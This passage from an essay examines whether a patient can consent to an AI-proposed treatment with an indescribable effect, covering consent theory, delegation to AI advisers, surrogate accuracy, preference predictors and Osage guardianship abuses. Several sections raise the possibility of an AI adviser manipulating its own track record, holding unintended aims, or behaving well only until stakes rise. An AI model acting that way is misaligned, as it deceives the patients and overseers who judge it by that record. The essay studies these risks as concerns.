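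Dougherty also requires more understanding than Millum and Bromwich do, even when the person asking cannot provide it. In his example, mortar fire has trapped a refugee under a damaged shelter. A medic can pull the refugee out at once, with a 50% risk of paralysis. The medic could also wait for engineers, who would do it safely, but the shelter has a 10% chance of collapsing first and killing the refugee. Or the medic could prop up the shelter with a beam, which would crush the refugee's foot. They share no language, so the medic gestures "shall I move you?" and the refugee gives a thumbs-up.

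The medic has hidden nothing and has done everything possible to explain. Dougherty says the thumbs-up still isn't valid consent, because the refugee doesn't know about the paralysis or the alternatives. Since valid consent is impossible, the medic must act in the refugee's best interests, which plausibly include the refugee's own preferences and values. A thumbs-down would carry more weight than the thumbs-up, because refusal has to meet a lower standard.

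Whether the consent is valid matters even if the medic may move the refugee anyway when this is the best option, because it changes the reason for acting. With valid consent, the medic could rely on the refugee's choice, even an unwise one, instead of having to be right about what is best.

Dougherty decides how much a person must understand by asking what consent is for. Consent protects people from others, and it also lets them waive that protection when they want something from someone. If the standard requires too little understanding, people lose the protection, and if it requires too much, they miss out on valuable dealings. He thinks a person must know roughly what the major risks and benefits are, and what alternatives she has.

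A patient does not always need to know the nature of a risk to consent to it. If she has tried and failed to understand an operation's side effects, she can still learn that there is a large chance of minor ones. If she then chooses to go ahead, she takes responsibility for what she still does not understand, and her consent can be valid. She could not take that responsibility if she had no idea that the risk existed, or how large it was.

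### What it means to understand

In *Grammar of 'understanding' in informed consent*, Bair (2026) follows the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein in treating understanding as an ability, so saying that someone understands means saying what she can do. Bair argues that hospitals instead treat understanding as an inner state that information produces, so they give patients the facts and then ask whether they have understood. If understanding is an ability, the right check would be a method such as teach-back, in which patients explain the proposal in their own words.

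The stroke-trial results support Bair's complaint about asking people whether they have understood. About 95% of participants felt well informed, including 93% of those who read the original form and then got a third of the answers wrong.

Bair's account also changes the sceptic's second premise. If understanding is an ability, "no human can understand this" must mean there is something no human can do with the information. A patient who cannot explain a treatment's chemistry may still compare it with the alternatives and say what would make her regret it. So the sceptic needs to specify which abilities consent requires.

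### Mechanisms, outcomes and an effect with no name

Doctors do not normally have to explain in depth how a treatment works. Dougherty notes that the usual legal list of what they must explain covers the treatment's nature and purpose, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives. People sometimes care about the means as well as the result. A volunteer might refuse to join a study that a tobacco company paid for, and where people fear that others might use their blood for sorcery, researchers may need to say exactly what they will do with the samples. But a sentence or two can convey facts like these.

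When no human can follow how a treatment works, the problem is mainly that people lack evidence that would help them predict when it will fail. A doctor can describe this as uncertainty about the outcome, which patients already have to deal with.

This exposes a weakness in the sceptical argument, because "material facts" can have a broad or a narrow meaning. If the term covers everything relevant, including mechanisms, the second premise is easy to believe, but the first would rule out consent to any new drug. If the term covers only the main outcomes and alternatives, the first premise is plausible, but the second is false of most proposals, however clever their author. A superintelligent system could offer a cure that works in a way no human understands, and a patient could still consent to it if she knew what it would do. The argument works only if an important outcome is beyond human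 understanding.

The unnamed effect may be such an outcome. Even so, people often consent to things without knowing what they will be like. If this made their consent invalid, nobody could consent to a new experience. Millum and Bromwich give the example of Ezra, who is about to have sex for the first time. He doesn't know how it will feel, and it turns out to be nothing like the films, but his consent is valid because he knows what he is allowing his partner to do.

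Ezra's case is easier than the woman's because the experience he couldn't imagine was over that afternoon and many people had been through it before him, whereas hers will last for the rest of her life. She can still learn a good deal about it without having a name for it, such as whether earlier patients still enjoy their work and care about the same people, and whether they would choose the treatment again. Their willingness to choose it again is weaker evidence than it seems, because the effect might have changed their judgement.

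If answers like these cover everything about the effect that matters to her, she can understand the material facts, and the second premise is false even of this offer. The premise is true if the effect matters in some way that nobody could observe or report. She cannot tell whether it is true, because she cannot ask about whatever the answers leave out.

### What follows for the treatment offer

On the standard view, then, the woman can validly accept only if a rough idea of the effect's size and likelihood counts as adequate understanding. The more detail defenders of that view require, the stronger they make the sceptic's case.

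Under Sreenivasan's argument, she could consent without understanding the proposal if an independent judge could reliably find that the benefits outweighed the risks. Doctors could count the healthy years of earlier patients, but no human could weigh the effect against those years, and the system isn't independent. Even with such a finding, Bromwich would require the woman to have some grasp of what she is permitting, because good prospects do not give anyone permission to alter a person's body.

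For Millum and Bromwich, much depends on whether the effect is part of the act or one of its consequences. If the treatment is an injection and the effect follows from it, she understands enough, just as a patient can agree to an operation without understanding its side effects. But if the system asks for permission to change her in this particular way, as a surgeon asks for permission to remove a kidney, she doesn't know what she would be permitting. Their account gives no obvious way to choose between these descriptions. The second seems fairer if the effect is certain, lasting and large, since calling it a side effect would let a proposer describe the act as only an injection.

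The rule in *When Understanding Fails* is easier for her to satisfy. Ordinary doctors do not offer treatments whose effects they cannot describe, and she can understand that this offer breaks that norm. Teach-back could confirm that she knows this and knows the change is permanent, but not that she understands the change itself.

On Dougherty's view, the system has no duty to disclose what it cannot convey, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. It must still tell her everything it can: that there is a permanent effect, how large it is, and that no description of it is available. If it does so, it has done nothing wrong, but her consent may still be invalid, as the refugee's was.

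Millum and Bromwich's test is harder to apply. The system has information about the effect and its relevance, and can expect her to want to hear about it, so the test appears to require disclosure. Millum and Bromwich also say that a researcher who explains the risks in English to a man, knowing that he speaks only Spanish, controls what he learns as much as if she had said nothing. But that researcher could have found an interpreter, and the system has no equivalent.

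Bromwich and Millum discuss a closer parallel, in which a researcher may withhold some facts to protect a colleague's privacy, even if a volunteer would want to know them, as long as she tells the volunteer that she is withholding something. The volunteer can then decide whether to go ahead without knowing. By the same reasoning, a system that admits it cannot describe the effect is not controlling the woman's decision by deceiving her. But Bromwich and Millum do not excuse a researcher who takes money to sign a contract that forbids her to reveal a drug's risks, because she should never have signed it. Similarly, if the system could have designed a slightly less effective treatment with no indescribable effects, and chose not to, it helped create the gap in what it can tell the woman.

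Dougherty's account offers her the clearest route to valid consent. If she knows roughly how good or bad the effect is likely to be for someone with her values, she can accept the risk of not knowing what it is. The system's rating would have to be accurate, and she would need good reason to believe it. If nobody can give her even a rough idea, she is in the refugee's position, and whether to treat her depends on her best interests. Her case is not an emergency, so there is time to ask someone else, but the system is the only source of information about the effect and is also requesting her consent.

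## Consenting to an adviser instead of to each proposal

The woman of sixty would be better off with an adviser who could follow the proposal and was independent of the system that made it. Such an adviser would probably have to be another AI. She could then give delegated consent, which means letting an adviser decide within set limits instead of agreeing to each proposal. This helps her only if the adviser is easier for her to judge than the treatment is.

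### Waivers, delegation and broad consent

People often agree to things they have not examined. Some delegate the decision, while others waive information, like a patient who says "don't tell me, just go ahead." *The patient and clinician experience of informed consent for surgery*, a review of interview studies, quotes a gallstone patient who didn't want to hear any argument and "just wanted the gallbladder out." He still makes the decision himself, but with less information. Millum and Bromwich's minimal test requires him to know that he is agreeing to have his gallbladder removed and to know how to refuse. He should probably also know that there are risks he could hear about, because someone who thinks there is nothing to hear hasn't waived anything.

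Not everyone will accept a waiver. In *Ethical concerns when recruiting children with cancer for research*, Swedish health workers describe parents who wanted to agree immediately and staff who insisted on informing them anyway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is fairly easy to accept a waiver that the patient can cancel, such as "spare me the details unless I ask for them." It is less clear that people can give up the right to change their minds about an intrusion into their bodies.

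A person who delegates hands over the decision itself. Suppose a man needs heart surgery, and the surgeon can't tell until his chest is open whether to repair a valve or replace it. He tells her to decide, but not to fit a mechanical valve, because he doesn't want to take blood thinners for life. He must understand which decision he is handing over, who will make it, what limits he has set and how long he has to change his mind, but he doesn't need to know how surgeons choose between valves. Bioethicists are usually wary of patients who give a doctor unlimited discretion, but this man hasn't done that, because he has ruled out a mechanical valve.

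With broad consent, a person agrees once to a class of future acts. The usual example is a biobank, which stores blood or tissue for research not yet planned. *Blanket Consent and Trust in the Biobanking Context* (Nielsen and Kongsholm, 2022) uses "broad" for consent to a fairly limited range of research, such as studies of one disease, and "blanket" for consent to research in general. The donor must understand the range and know who will enforce it. An ethics committee often approves each new project, and *Patients' decision to contribute to a biobank* lists this safeguard as part of the case for broad consent.

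Nielsen and Kongsholm defend even blanket consent if the biobank has robust oversight. They point out that if Amy lets Ben borrow her shovel whenever she isn't using it, he has more chances to misuse it than if she lent it once, but her consent is no more dubious. Their argument seems right for shovels, because Amy knows what people do with them and can ask for hers back.

Donors are divided over what kind of consent they want to give. In a US survey, *Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent for Donations*, nearly 44% found blanket consent unacceptable and 38% called it the worst option offered, but 45% said the worst option was being asked to consent to each study. *If you give them your little finger* reports interviews with people who had left Norway's HUNT biobank. They had signed a broad consent form, but it felt like blanket consent because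 nobody had told them what the researchers would not do.

A broad permission can also cover less than the people relying on it assume. At Alder Hey Hospital in England, some parents had agreed to the removal of tissue from their children's bodies and later learned that the hospital had removed organs. Organs are made of tissue, but the philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *Some limits of informed consent*, argues that the parents were right to say they had never agreed to this. Consent to an act under one description doesn't automatically extend to everything that the description logically implies or the act causes.

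A waiver would not help the woman, because the system has no description of the effect that she could decline to hear. Broad consent to "any treatment the system recommends" would have the Alder Hey problem in an extreme form. Under delegation, someone on her side would at least look at the proposal when it arrived.

### Consent that rests on trust

In practice, much consent already rests on trust. A speaker at the Australasian Association of Bioethics and Health Law conference (2025) said that people first sense how important a decision is and how trustworthy the setting seems, then decide how much effort to spend on the details. *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts* suggests that most research volunteers agree to take part because they trust the researcher as an expert, not because they understand how the study will work.

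Kongsholm and Kappel argue that consent based on trust is not morally inferior to consent based on information, because it protects autonomy and voluntariness just as well and leaves people no more open to manipulation or exploitation. In response, Segerdahl (2017) would rather not split consent into two kinds. A biobank that explains why it can't name its future projects is informing donors and also giving them a reason to trust it.

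Martin (2023), in *Trustworthiness as information*, makes the boldest claim, that trustworthiness can itself be the information that satisfies the understanding requirement. He observes that delegation often depends on trust rather than on knowing the details of what the other person will do. Consent is related to delegation, since both change what someone else may do. If Martin is right, a woman who knows that her adviser is trustworthy may already understand enough. Merely trusting the adviser would not be enough, since the patients in Brooklyn presumably trusted their hospital and learned nothing about the injections from that trust.

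People who consent on trust also differ in how aware they are of what they don't understand. *All you Need is Trust?*, a study of genomic research in Sri Lanka, found that some participants knew they did not fully understand the project when they agreed to it, while others were plainly mistaken about how it would benefit them. The first group is in a much better position, because nobody can take responsibility, in Dougherty's sense, for a gap they don't know about. The woman of sixty would be in the first group, because the system has told her that there is something it can't explain.

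People can feel that their trust is well founded when it isn't. *A qualitative study of participants' views on re-consent in a longitudinal biobank* interviewed 24 volunteers in the Generation Scotland project. Twenty-two remembered few details of the consent process but were sure it had been proper, because otherwise they wouldn't have signed. This reasoning is circular, since it uses their signatures as evidence that they were right to sign.

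Critics of the old model of medicine said it had the same flaw, as O'Neill (2002) describes in *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics*. They argued that patients trusted doctors as small children trust parents, because they had no alternative and couldn't tell well-placed from misplaced trust. The reformers wanted to inform patients until they could judge proposals for themselves, but nobody can do that for the woman. *Trust but verify* adds the political worry that declaring that medicine needs people's trust is "an invitation to abuse."

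O'Neill's own remedy requires less of patients. She thinks the point of consent is to assure people that nobody is deceiving or coercing them. For that they need a limited amount of accurate information, an easy way to get more so they can check that they are not being deceived, and an easy way to withdraw so they can check that they are not being coerced. In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001), she also wants people to have simple ways to check that what happens is what they agreed to. She writes that without trustworthy institutions, asking people to choose among incomprehensible options may "legitimate nothing."

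The woman could use most of these checks on an adviser, but not on the unnamed effect, because she would soon reach questions about it that had no answers.

### Raz on following someone else's judgement

Even well-placed trust doesn't explain why one adult should do as another says. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what justifies "subjecting one's will to that of another," and answers with his "service conception" of authority.

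A patient on warfarin, a drug that prevents clots but can cause bleeding, already has strong reasons to avoid both. The clinic that sets her dose can weigh those reasons better than she can. For Raz, an authority is normally justified when people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by working out the answer themselves. The directive then replaces their own estimate. If the patient averaged the clinic's dose with her own hunch, she would count the same reasons twice and usually end up with a worse dose.

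Raz makes an exception for matters where it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. Choosing a spouse is probably one such matter. A permanent change to one's mind might be another, in which case even a perfect adviser should not decide it.

*The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), which applies Raz's theory to generative AI, lists two practical conditions that an authority must also meet. It must be able to communicate its directives, and people must be able to tell what a directive requires without reconsidering the reasons for it. An AI adviser could easily meet both, because an instruction such as "Decline the treatment" is clear even if the reasoning behind it is strange.

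None of this gives the adviser a right to decide for the woman. As Rost notes, the philosopher David Estlund calls inferring authority from superior knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy." The doctor with the liquid nitrogen, for example, was right about the mole but still needed the man's permission. Raz's account can help the woman judge when it would be sensible to appoint an adviser, but the adviser's permission to act has to come from her.

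### Should an AI's view replace one's own?

*The Death of the Legal Author* separates practical authority, which gives people reasons to act, from epistemic authority, which gives them reasons to believe. An adviser may have both. It might tell the woman to decline, or tell her that the unnamed effect is mild and leave the decision to her. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks how people should treat an AI's factual claims when it is more reliable than they are.

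One answer, which Lange calls AI preemptionism, applies Raz's idea to belief. It holds that the AI's verdict should replace a person's own reasons, because giving those reasons any weight makes her less accurate. Suppose an adviser answers 95 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, the woman answers 60 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, they will disagree on 41 questions, and the adviser will be right on 38 of those. If she follows her own view in half of their disagreements, she will average 77.5 correct answers, instead of the 95 she would get by always deferring.

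Lange sees three problems with complete deference. The AI may have missed something that the user knows, and its record makes people assume that it has taken everything into account. It also shows none of the hesitation or incoherence that can alert people to a failing human expert. And a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained verdict has no other grounds for her belief. Lange therefore prefers a "total evidence" view, on which the AI's output counts as one reason among others, though often a very strong one. This should also help people keep their own skills.

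The two views are closer than they sound. If the woman weighs her opinion correctly against the adviser's, hers will count for so little that she will nearly always defer. She gains by weighing only if she can spot some of the 3 questions on which she is right and the adviser is wrong. Lange's conditions for withholding deference are best read as ways of spotting them:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the AI.
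- There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider.

If none of these applies, she should defer.

The first condition matters most for the treatment offer. Nobody has validated any adviser's judgement of effects that humans can't describe, and she can know this without understanding the effect. So on Lange's account she might defer to an adviser about the twenty healthy years, where doctors can compare its predictions with what happened to earlier patients, but not about the effect.

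### When the adviser shapes its own record

Preemptionism, the total evidence view and Raz's account all rely on the adviser's record. Rost's objection that a superintelligent authority could distort its own track record therefore applies to a private adviser too. Suppose such an adviser has managed the woman's health for ten years and she feels well. She can't know how those years would have gone under her old doctor. If she judges the adviser by how contented she feels, it could favour treatments that make people contented over ones that keep them well.

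Changing the measure may not help. Rost argues that the more capable party may be the only one able to tell whether a measure still captures what people care about. People would then need the adviser's help to decide how to assess the adviser.

The objection is weaker when people other than the adviser keep the record. An adviser to individual patients has no obvious power over national death statistics, and researchers can compare its clients with similar people who have no adviser or a different one. Rost is considering an authority that changes the whole society it governs, which makes such comparisons much harder. They would also be harder if everyone used the same adviser.

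### Does delegation only move the problem?

Rost's objection leads to a general argument against delegating, called the regress argument. To delegate validly, a person needs grounds for trusting the adviser. But judging an adviser clever enough to assess the proposal is as hard as judging the proposal itself, so delegating gains her nothing. Hiring a second adviser to vet the first raises the same problem again.

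In ordinary life, advisers are easier to judge than proposals. People who couldn't perform an operation can still find out whether a surgeon has a licence and how her patients fared. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) says that empirical verification, trust and shared interests let patients rely on doctors without monitoring each decision, but warns that all three are often missing when computer systems exercise power. Patients can judge doctors partly because people in medicine spent a long time building ways to do it, and someone would have to build the equivalent for AI advisers.

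An adviser's incentives are probably the easiest thing to judge. The woman can fully understand that the company running her adviser earns a fee whenever she accepts, even though she understands nothing of the treatment. That gives her a good reason to look elsewhere, even if this adviser is honest. But the absence of a fee doesn't show that an adviser is loyal. A human adviser with no money at stake and a career to protect has fairly predictable motives, while an AI might have picked up aims in training that nobody intended. Experiments could partly settle whether lay people can pick out honest advisers.

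An adviser's past results give her only limited assurance. If it has made 300 decisions without a known failure, she still can't safely rule out a true failure rate of 1%, because an adviser with that rate would have about a 5% chance of such a record. At that rate, an adviser that made 100 decisions for her would have a 63% chance of getting at least one badly wrong. The record also includes only the failures that someone noticed. These figures assume that the adviser won't stop behaving well once the stakes are high enough, and that future cases will resemble past ones. But 300 good decisions about hips and blood pressure are weak evidence of how well it would judge an effect that no one can describe.

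A defender of delegation might say that the woman has to judge her adviser only once and can then rely on it for hundreds of proposals. That is a good answer if "as hard" means "as much work," but not if it means that she can't judge the adviser at all.

Still, the regress argument is overstated, because it depends on all evidence about an adviser being as hard for her to get as evidence about the treatment's effects. Evidence about ownership, fees and ordinary medical results is easier to get. She can also choose an adviser that had no part in making the offer. Dougherty's route to valid consent required a rough rating of the effect and good reason to believe it, and a rating from someone who gains nothing from her decision is better evidence than the system's own. But the adviser must be able to assess the effect for itself, because if it relies only on what the system told it, she still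 has a single source.

### The treatment offer as a written mandate

The heart patient gave his surgeon one spoken restriction. An adviser that might make decisions for years needs a fuller set of restrictions, which the woman could write down.

| Term | What she might write | What she can understand |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | You may accept or decline medical treatment for me. You may not decide about my money or my family. | Nearly all of it, though there will be borderline cases |
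| Forbidden outcomes | Never accept anything likely to leave me in lasting pain, unable to recognise my family, or unable to cancel this mandate. | The outcomes, but not every way they could come about |
| Reporting | Tell me in plain words what you plan to accept, what I gain and lose, and what you can't explain. Then wait 30 days. | The term itself, but only part of some reports |
| Revocation | I can cancel this at any time without giving a reason. | All of it |
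| Expiry | This ends after six months unless I renew it. | All of it |
| Default | If you are in doubt, or I don't answer your report, decline. | The rule, but not always what it costs her |

Most of these terms concern things she already understands. To forbid an outcome, she only needs to know what it would be like. The Generation Scotland volunteers valued much the same thing, a clear statement of what would not happen. The default relies on the lower standard for refusal, but an overcautious adviser could deprive her of twenty healthy years. Reports have the weakness of any summary, because the adviser chooses what to leave out. O'Neill's suggestion of layered information, a short report first and more detail on request, would help a little.

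She can forbid only what she can name, so her list doesn't include the unnamed effect. She could add a general ban: "Never accept a lasting effect that you can't describe to me." She understands this ban, but it rules out the treatment. To leave the offer open, she would have to add an exception, perhaps "unless you are confident that I would welcome it, judged by the values I hold today." She understands the exception too, but applying it depends on the adviser's judgement in the very area where nobody has validated that judgement. If the adviser accepts under this exception, she has permitted the effect only through the adviser's decision, and her permission is no sounder than her grounds for appointing the adviser.

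A mandate therefore works well for the many proposals whose results she can understand even though she cannot follow the reasoning. For the treatment offer, it reduces the question to whether she should sign one exception.

### Effects that defeat revocation

Revocation and expiry matter so much because they protect her if she is wrong about the adviser. Rost gives the example of Cincinnatus, whom the Romans made dictator in 458 BC to deal with a military crisis. The office had a six-month limit, and he resigned after sixteen days, once the crisis was over. But Rost points out that a dictator was only somewhat more powerful than the people around him, who could monitor him and punish him for staying on. When such conditions weaken, emergency powers tend to last, so a written expiry date binds an adviser only if someone else can switch the adviser off.

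Even with an obedient adviser, some effects, most obviously permanent ones, would make her right to cancel worthless. O'Neill notes that a patient can stop chemotherapy but can't have an appendix put back. If the woman cancels the mandate a week after the injection, she prevents the next treatment, but the effects of this one remain.

Hidden effects also weaken the right to withdraw. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* observes that this right is useful only to people who know what researchers are doing with their samples, and that withdrawal becomes extremely difficult once a biobank has anonymised and linked the data. Similarly, a patient won't withdraw consent because of a change she never notices, and she may be unable to take back information about her body that the system has already combined with other people's.

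Long reliance on the adviser could have a similar result. Lange worries that experts who always defer will lose their expertise. Similarly, a patient who has let an adviser decide everything for fifteen years may feel unable to manage without it and be afraid to cancel, even though she is still free to.

The most troubling possibility is that the treatment changes what she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses "transformative experiences," which radically alter what people know or who they are, including their core preferences. If the unnamed effect is one of these, she will have different values after the injection when she decides whether to cancel the mandate and whether to renew it at six months. She may be sincerely glad of the change, but her gladness would not show whether she would have approved of it when she signed. For this treatment, her right to cancel protects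 her fully only during the 30 days before the injection.

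## Surrogates and guardians: deciding for someone who cannot decide

A written mandate works only for someone who can still choose an adviser. Patients in a coma or with advanced dementia can't, so a surrogate decides for them, usually a spouse, an adult child or someone the patient named earlier. If no human can understand the treatment offer, the woman of sixty might also count as needing a surrogate, at least for this decision. Whether a surrogate would help her depends on how surrogates should choose and how well they do it.

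### The order of standards

A surrogate should first look for wishes the patient recorded, for instance in an advance directive, a document stating what treatment someone wants if they lose capacity. If there are none, or they don't cover the situation, the surrogate uses substituted judgment and tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. If nobody knows enough about the patient's values to do this, the surrogate uses the best-interests standard, which means choosing what is best for the patient.

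*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a hypothetical 70-year-old man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. With a few more invented details, each of the three standards gives a different answer.

| Standard | What the surrogate has to go on | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded wishes | Ten years ago he wrote, "If I no longer know my wife, do nothing to prolong my life." | Comfort care only |
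| Substituted judgment | He wrote nothing down, but he always took his pills and twice walked out of hospitals. | Antibiotic tablets at home |
| Best interests | Nobody knows what he would have wanted. He enjoys his days, and hospital offers the best chance of recovery. | Hospital |

When a family knows all of these things, the document normally comes first, and the man dies even though he enjoys his days. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended results like this because he thought people's considered views about their whole lives should govern how those lives end. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that this sacrifices a contented patient's present interests to values he no longer holds.

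*Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out that substituted judgment combines a factual question (what the patient would have decided) with a moral claim (that others should now act on the answer). Dworkin and Dresser disagree about the moral claim, while research on surrogates' accuracy concerns only the factual question.

### How well surrogates predict

Researchers can't ask a comatose patient whether the surrogate guessed right, so they ask people who still have capacity what they would want in imagined situations, and separately ask their surrogates to predict the answers. In one scenario, someone has spent months in a coma after a stroke and will probably never wake, and the question is whether doctors should try to revive this person if their heart stops.

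Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler had pooled 16 such studies a year earlier, in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help either.

A long illness can require many decisions. If each one has a 68% chance of matching the patient's wishes and the errors are independent, the chance that ten decisions all match is 0.68¹⁰, or about 2%. On average, about three of the ten would not match.

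The errors probably aren't independent, however. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates wanted to respect their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. Some of their mistakes may have come from differences in how much risk each partner would accept. A husband who is more cautious than his wife will tend to repeat the same kind of mistake. This makes the chance of ten correct decisions in a row higher than 2%, but it also makes long runs of mistakes more likely.

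Later figures are close to those of 2006. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports median agreement of 71%, with individual results from 33% to 100%. It also describes two studies from the 1990s that linked better predictions to discussing the patient's preferences or hearing the patient talk about values. But *I Wish I Knew*, which examined older couples, suggests that such conversations mainly make surrogates less likely to answer "I don't know," which is no improvement if their new answers are wrong.

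A surrogate can also score well while knowing little about the patient. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* compared the answers of 200 patient-surrogate pairs. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who answered "yes" for everyone would have been right more often. Kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.18 for this scenario and slightly below zero for one about joining a clinical trial.

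*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* goes further and states that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. That fits the stroke scenarios fairly well, but the 68% figure alone can't confirm it, because the accuracy expected from chance depends on how evenly the patients' answers were split. The same paper cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably, so a surrogate might remember exactly what a patient said two years ago and still get the decision wrong.

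All these surrogates could at least picture the options, since most people know roughly what a coma is and what it means to restart a heart. Nobody has measured how well a husband predicts his wife's choice when neither can imagine one of the outcomes.

### Predicting preferences from data

In their 2007 paper, Shalowitz and colleagues tried replacing the surrogate with a crude rule. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse. The rule used no information about the individual except the medical situation. In scenarios from earlier studies, it was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for surrogates, who had often known the patient for decades. Both scores exceed 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than average.

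In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed something along these lines, called the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey large numbers of people about their treatment preferences, along with their age, religion, education, values and experience of illness. A statistical model would then estimate how likely a particular patient was to want a particular treatment. If 90% of similar people would refuse antibiotics in the pneumonia patient's situation, he probably would too.

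Critics objected that this treats a person as a sample of a group. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues replied in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They proposed training a language model further on material about one patient, such as emails, social media posts and medical records, to predict that patient's choice. They have described the model as a "digital psychological twin."

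Nobody has yet finished and formally tested a full version of the personalized predictor, but researchers have tried several related systems. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used conventional machine learning on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether someone would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Its models were up to 70.6% accurate and did better than the participants' partners. Two of the developers, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, had earlier been sceptical of the personalized predictor.

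Language models have done about as well in some tests and badly in others. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 sample choices from 50 synthetic patients modelled on real people with a history of cancer. Each choice was between two treatments that differed in expected survival, cost and limits on health. With 28 sample choices, the model predicted new ones with about 70% accuracy. In a separate test, its accuracy was 53% with five samples, barely better than chance, and 64% with ten. Adding more samples after that helped little.

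*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could use 20 of a person's earlier decisions to predict how that person would allocate a kidney. Seeing those decisions improved the models' predictions little or not at all. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions reached about 82% accuracy when people had to choose one patient or the other. The decisions therefore contained enough information to predict individual choices, but the language models failed to use it.

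The highest score for medical decisions comes from a small workshop study. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 15 people in Singapore train an AI agent to make CPR decisions for them. Across five scenarios, from a treatable infection to a final illness in which relatives disagreed, participants agreed with the agent 86.7% of the time. This is higher than the usual 68%, but participants had entered their preferences before each scenario, and a real surrogate rarely has such a recent statement of the patient's views on the exact decision to be made.

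The models in the cancer and CPR studies are now several generations old, so current systems might do better, but they would still be hard to check on the patients who need them. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues concede that no method of predicting an incapacitated patient's wishes can be validated directly. If a patient dies after doctors withhold treatment, nobody can ask the patient whether that was the right decision. If the patient recovers, the illness may have changed what they want. Researchers therefore have to test predictors mainly by asking people who are still competent about hypothetical scenarios.

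### Objections to the predictors

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalized predictor fails whether or not the patient left useful evidence. Suppose a woman once emailed her sister about not wanting a ventilator. The family would do better to read the email, because training a model on it discards the date, the recipient and any sign of whether she was joking. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will still answer in her style, using patterns from the general population. The family couldn't tell whether the answer was based on something she wrote or on those patterns.

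Marchegiani would use AI to find the patient's own statements and show them word for word, with their source and date. The next of kin would then work with the doctors to decide what the statements mean.

This seems a better tool when there is a clear statement to find. But hundreds of small remarks about hospitals, risk and dependence might together predict a choice that no single remark reveals. A model might combine them better than a grieving family could, but the family would have to take its answer on trust, and that answer can change with the wording of the question. Earp and colleagues reply that people's answers depend on wording too, and that only testing can show whether people or models are more reliable.

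Another objection, from Starke and Jox, is that respecting a patient's autonomy takes not only an accurate guess but an understanding of the patient's reasons, which people learn through a shared history. Earp and colleagues answer that a preference may not have come from reasoning, and that whether a model "understands" reasons depends on what the word means. They also present the predictor as support for surrogates, so a relative who knows the patient's reasons could overrule it.

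Most people seem willing to accept this kind of help. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, describe a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9% wanted a predictor to play a part in decisions if a car accident left them unable to decide. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea, but many thought surrogates should keep control of the decision. Some feared hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care. The five who opposed predictors said they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, so a better prediction of the patient's wishes would not have helped them.

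### Guardianship

A surrogate normally decides about treatment, while a guardian has legal power over a whole area of another person's life, such as money, health or where to live. A court usually appoints the guardian, and the person, called the ward, loses the right to decide in that area. Guardianship can protect someone with severe dementia from fraud or eviction, but it also gives the guardian control of the money the ward would need to hire a lawyer and object.

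The guardians of Osage people in Oklahoma in the 1920s are among the worst examples. Schilling (2023) writes in *How Marriage and Murder Were Used to Steal Osage Oil Riches* that the Osage Nation owned the oil under its land and that its members were then the richest people per head in the world. Oil leases brought in more than $30 million in 1923 alone.

In March 1921, the U.S. Congress (1921) passed an act that gave adults with a "certificate of competency" their full share of this income every quarter. Adults without a certificate received $1,000 a quarter, unless they had a guardian, who received their income instead. By 1925, when an average quarterly share was $3,350, many guardians were keeping everything above the $1,000.

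The law of the time tied competence to race. The 1921 act also removed restrictions on selling land, but only for Osage adults of "less than one-half Indian blood." Another act, approved the same day for the neighbouring Quapaw, let the Secretary of the Interior lift restrictions on a landowner found to be "as competent as the average white man" in business.

Local judges gave guardianships to political supporters. In 1924 the Indian Rights Association, an advocacy group, estimated that guardians had stolen at least $8 million directly from their wards' accounts. That year the Interior Department charged two dozen guardians with corruption, and all the cases ended in pleas.

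Many wards also died. The journalist David Grann found a government logbook showing that eight of one guardian's 11 wards had died. A register held by the National Archives lists Ernest Burkhart as guardian of his own two children. Burkhart received a life sentence for his part in a plot to kill his wife Mollie's family and inherit their oil rights.

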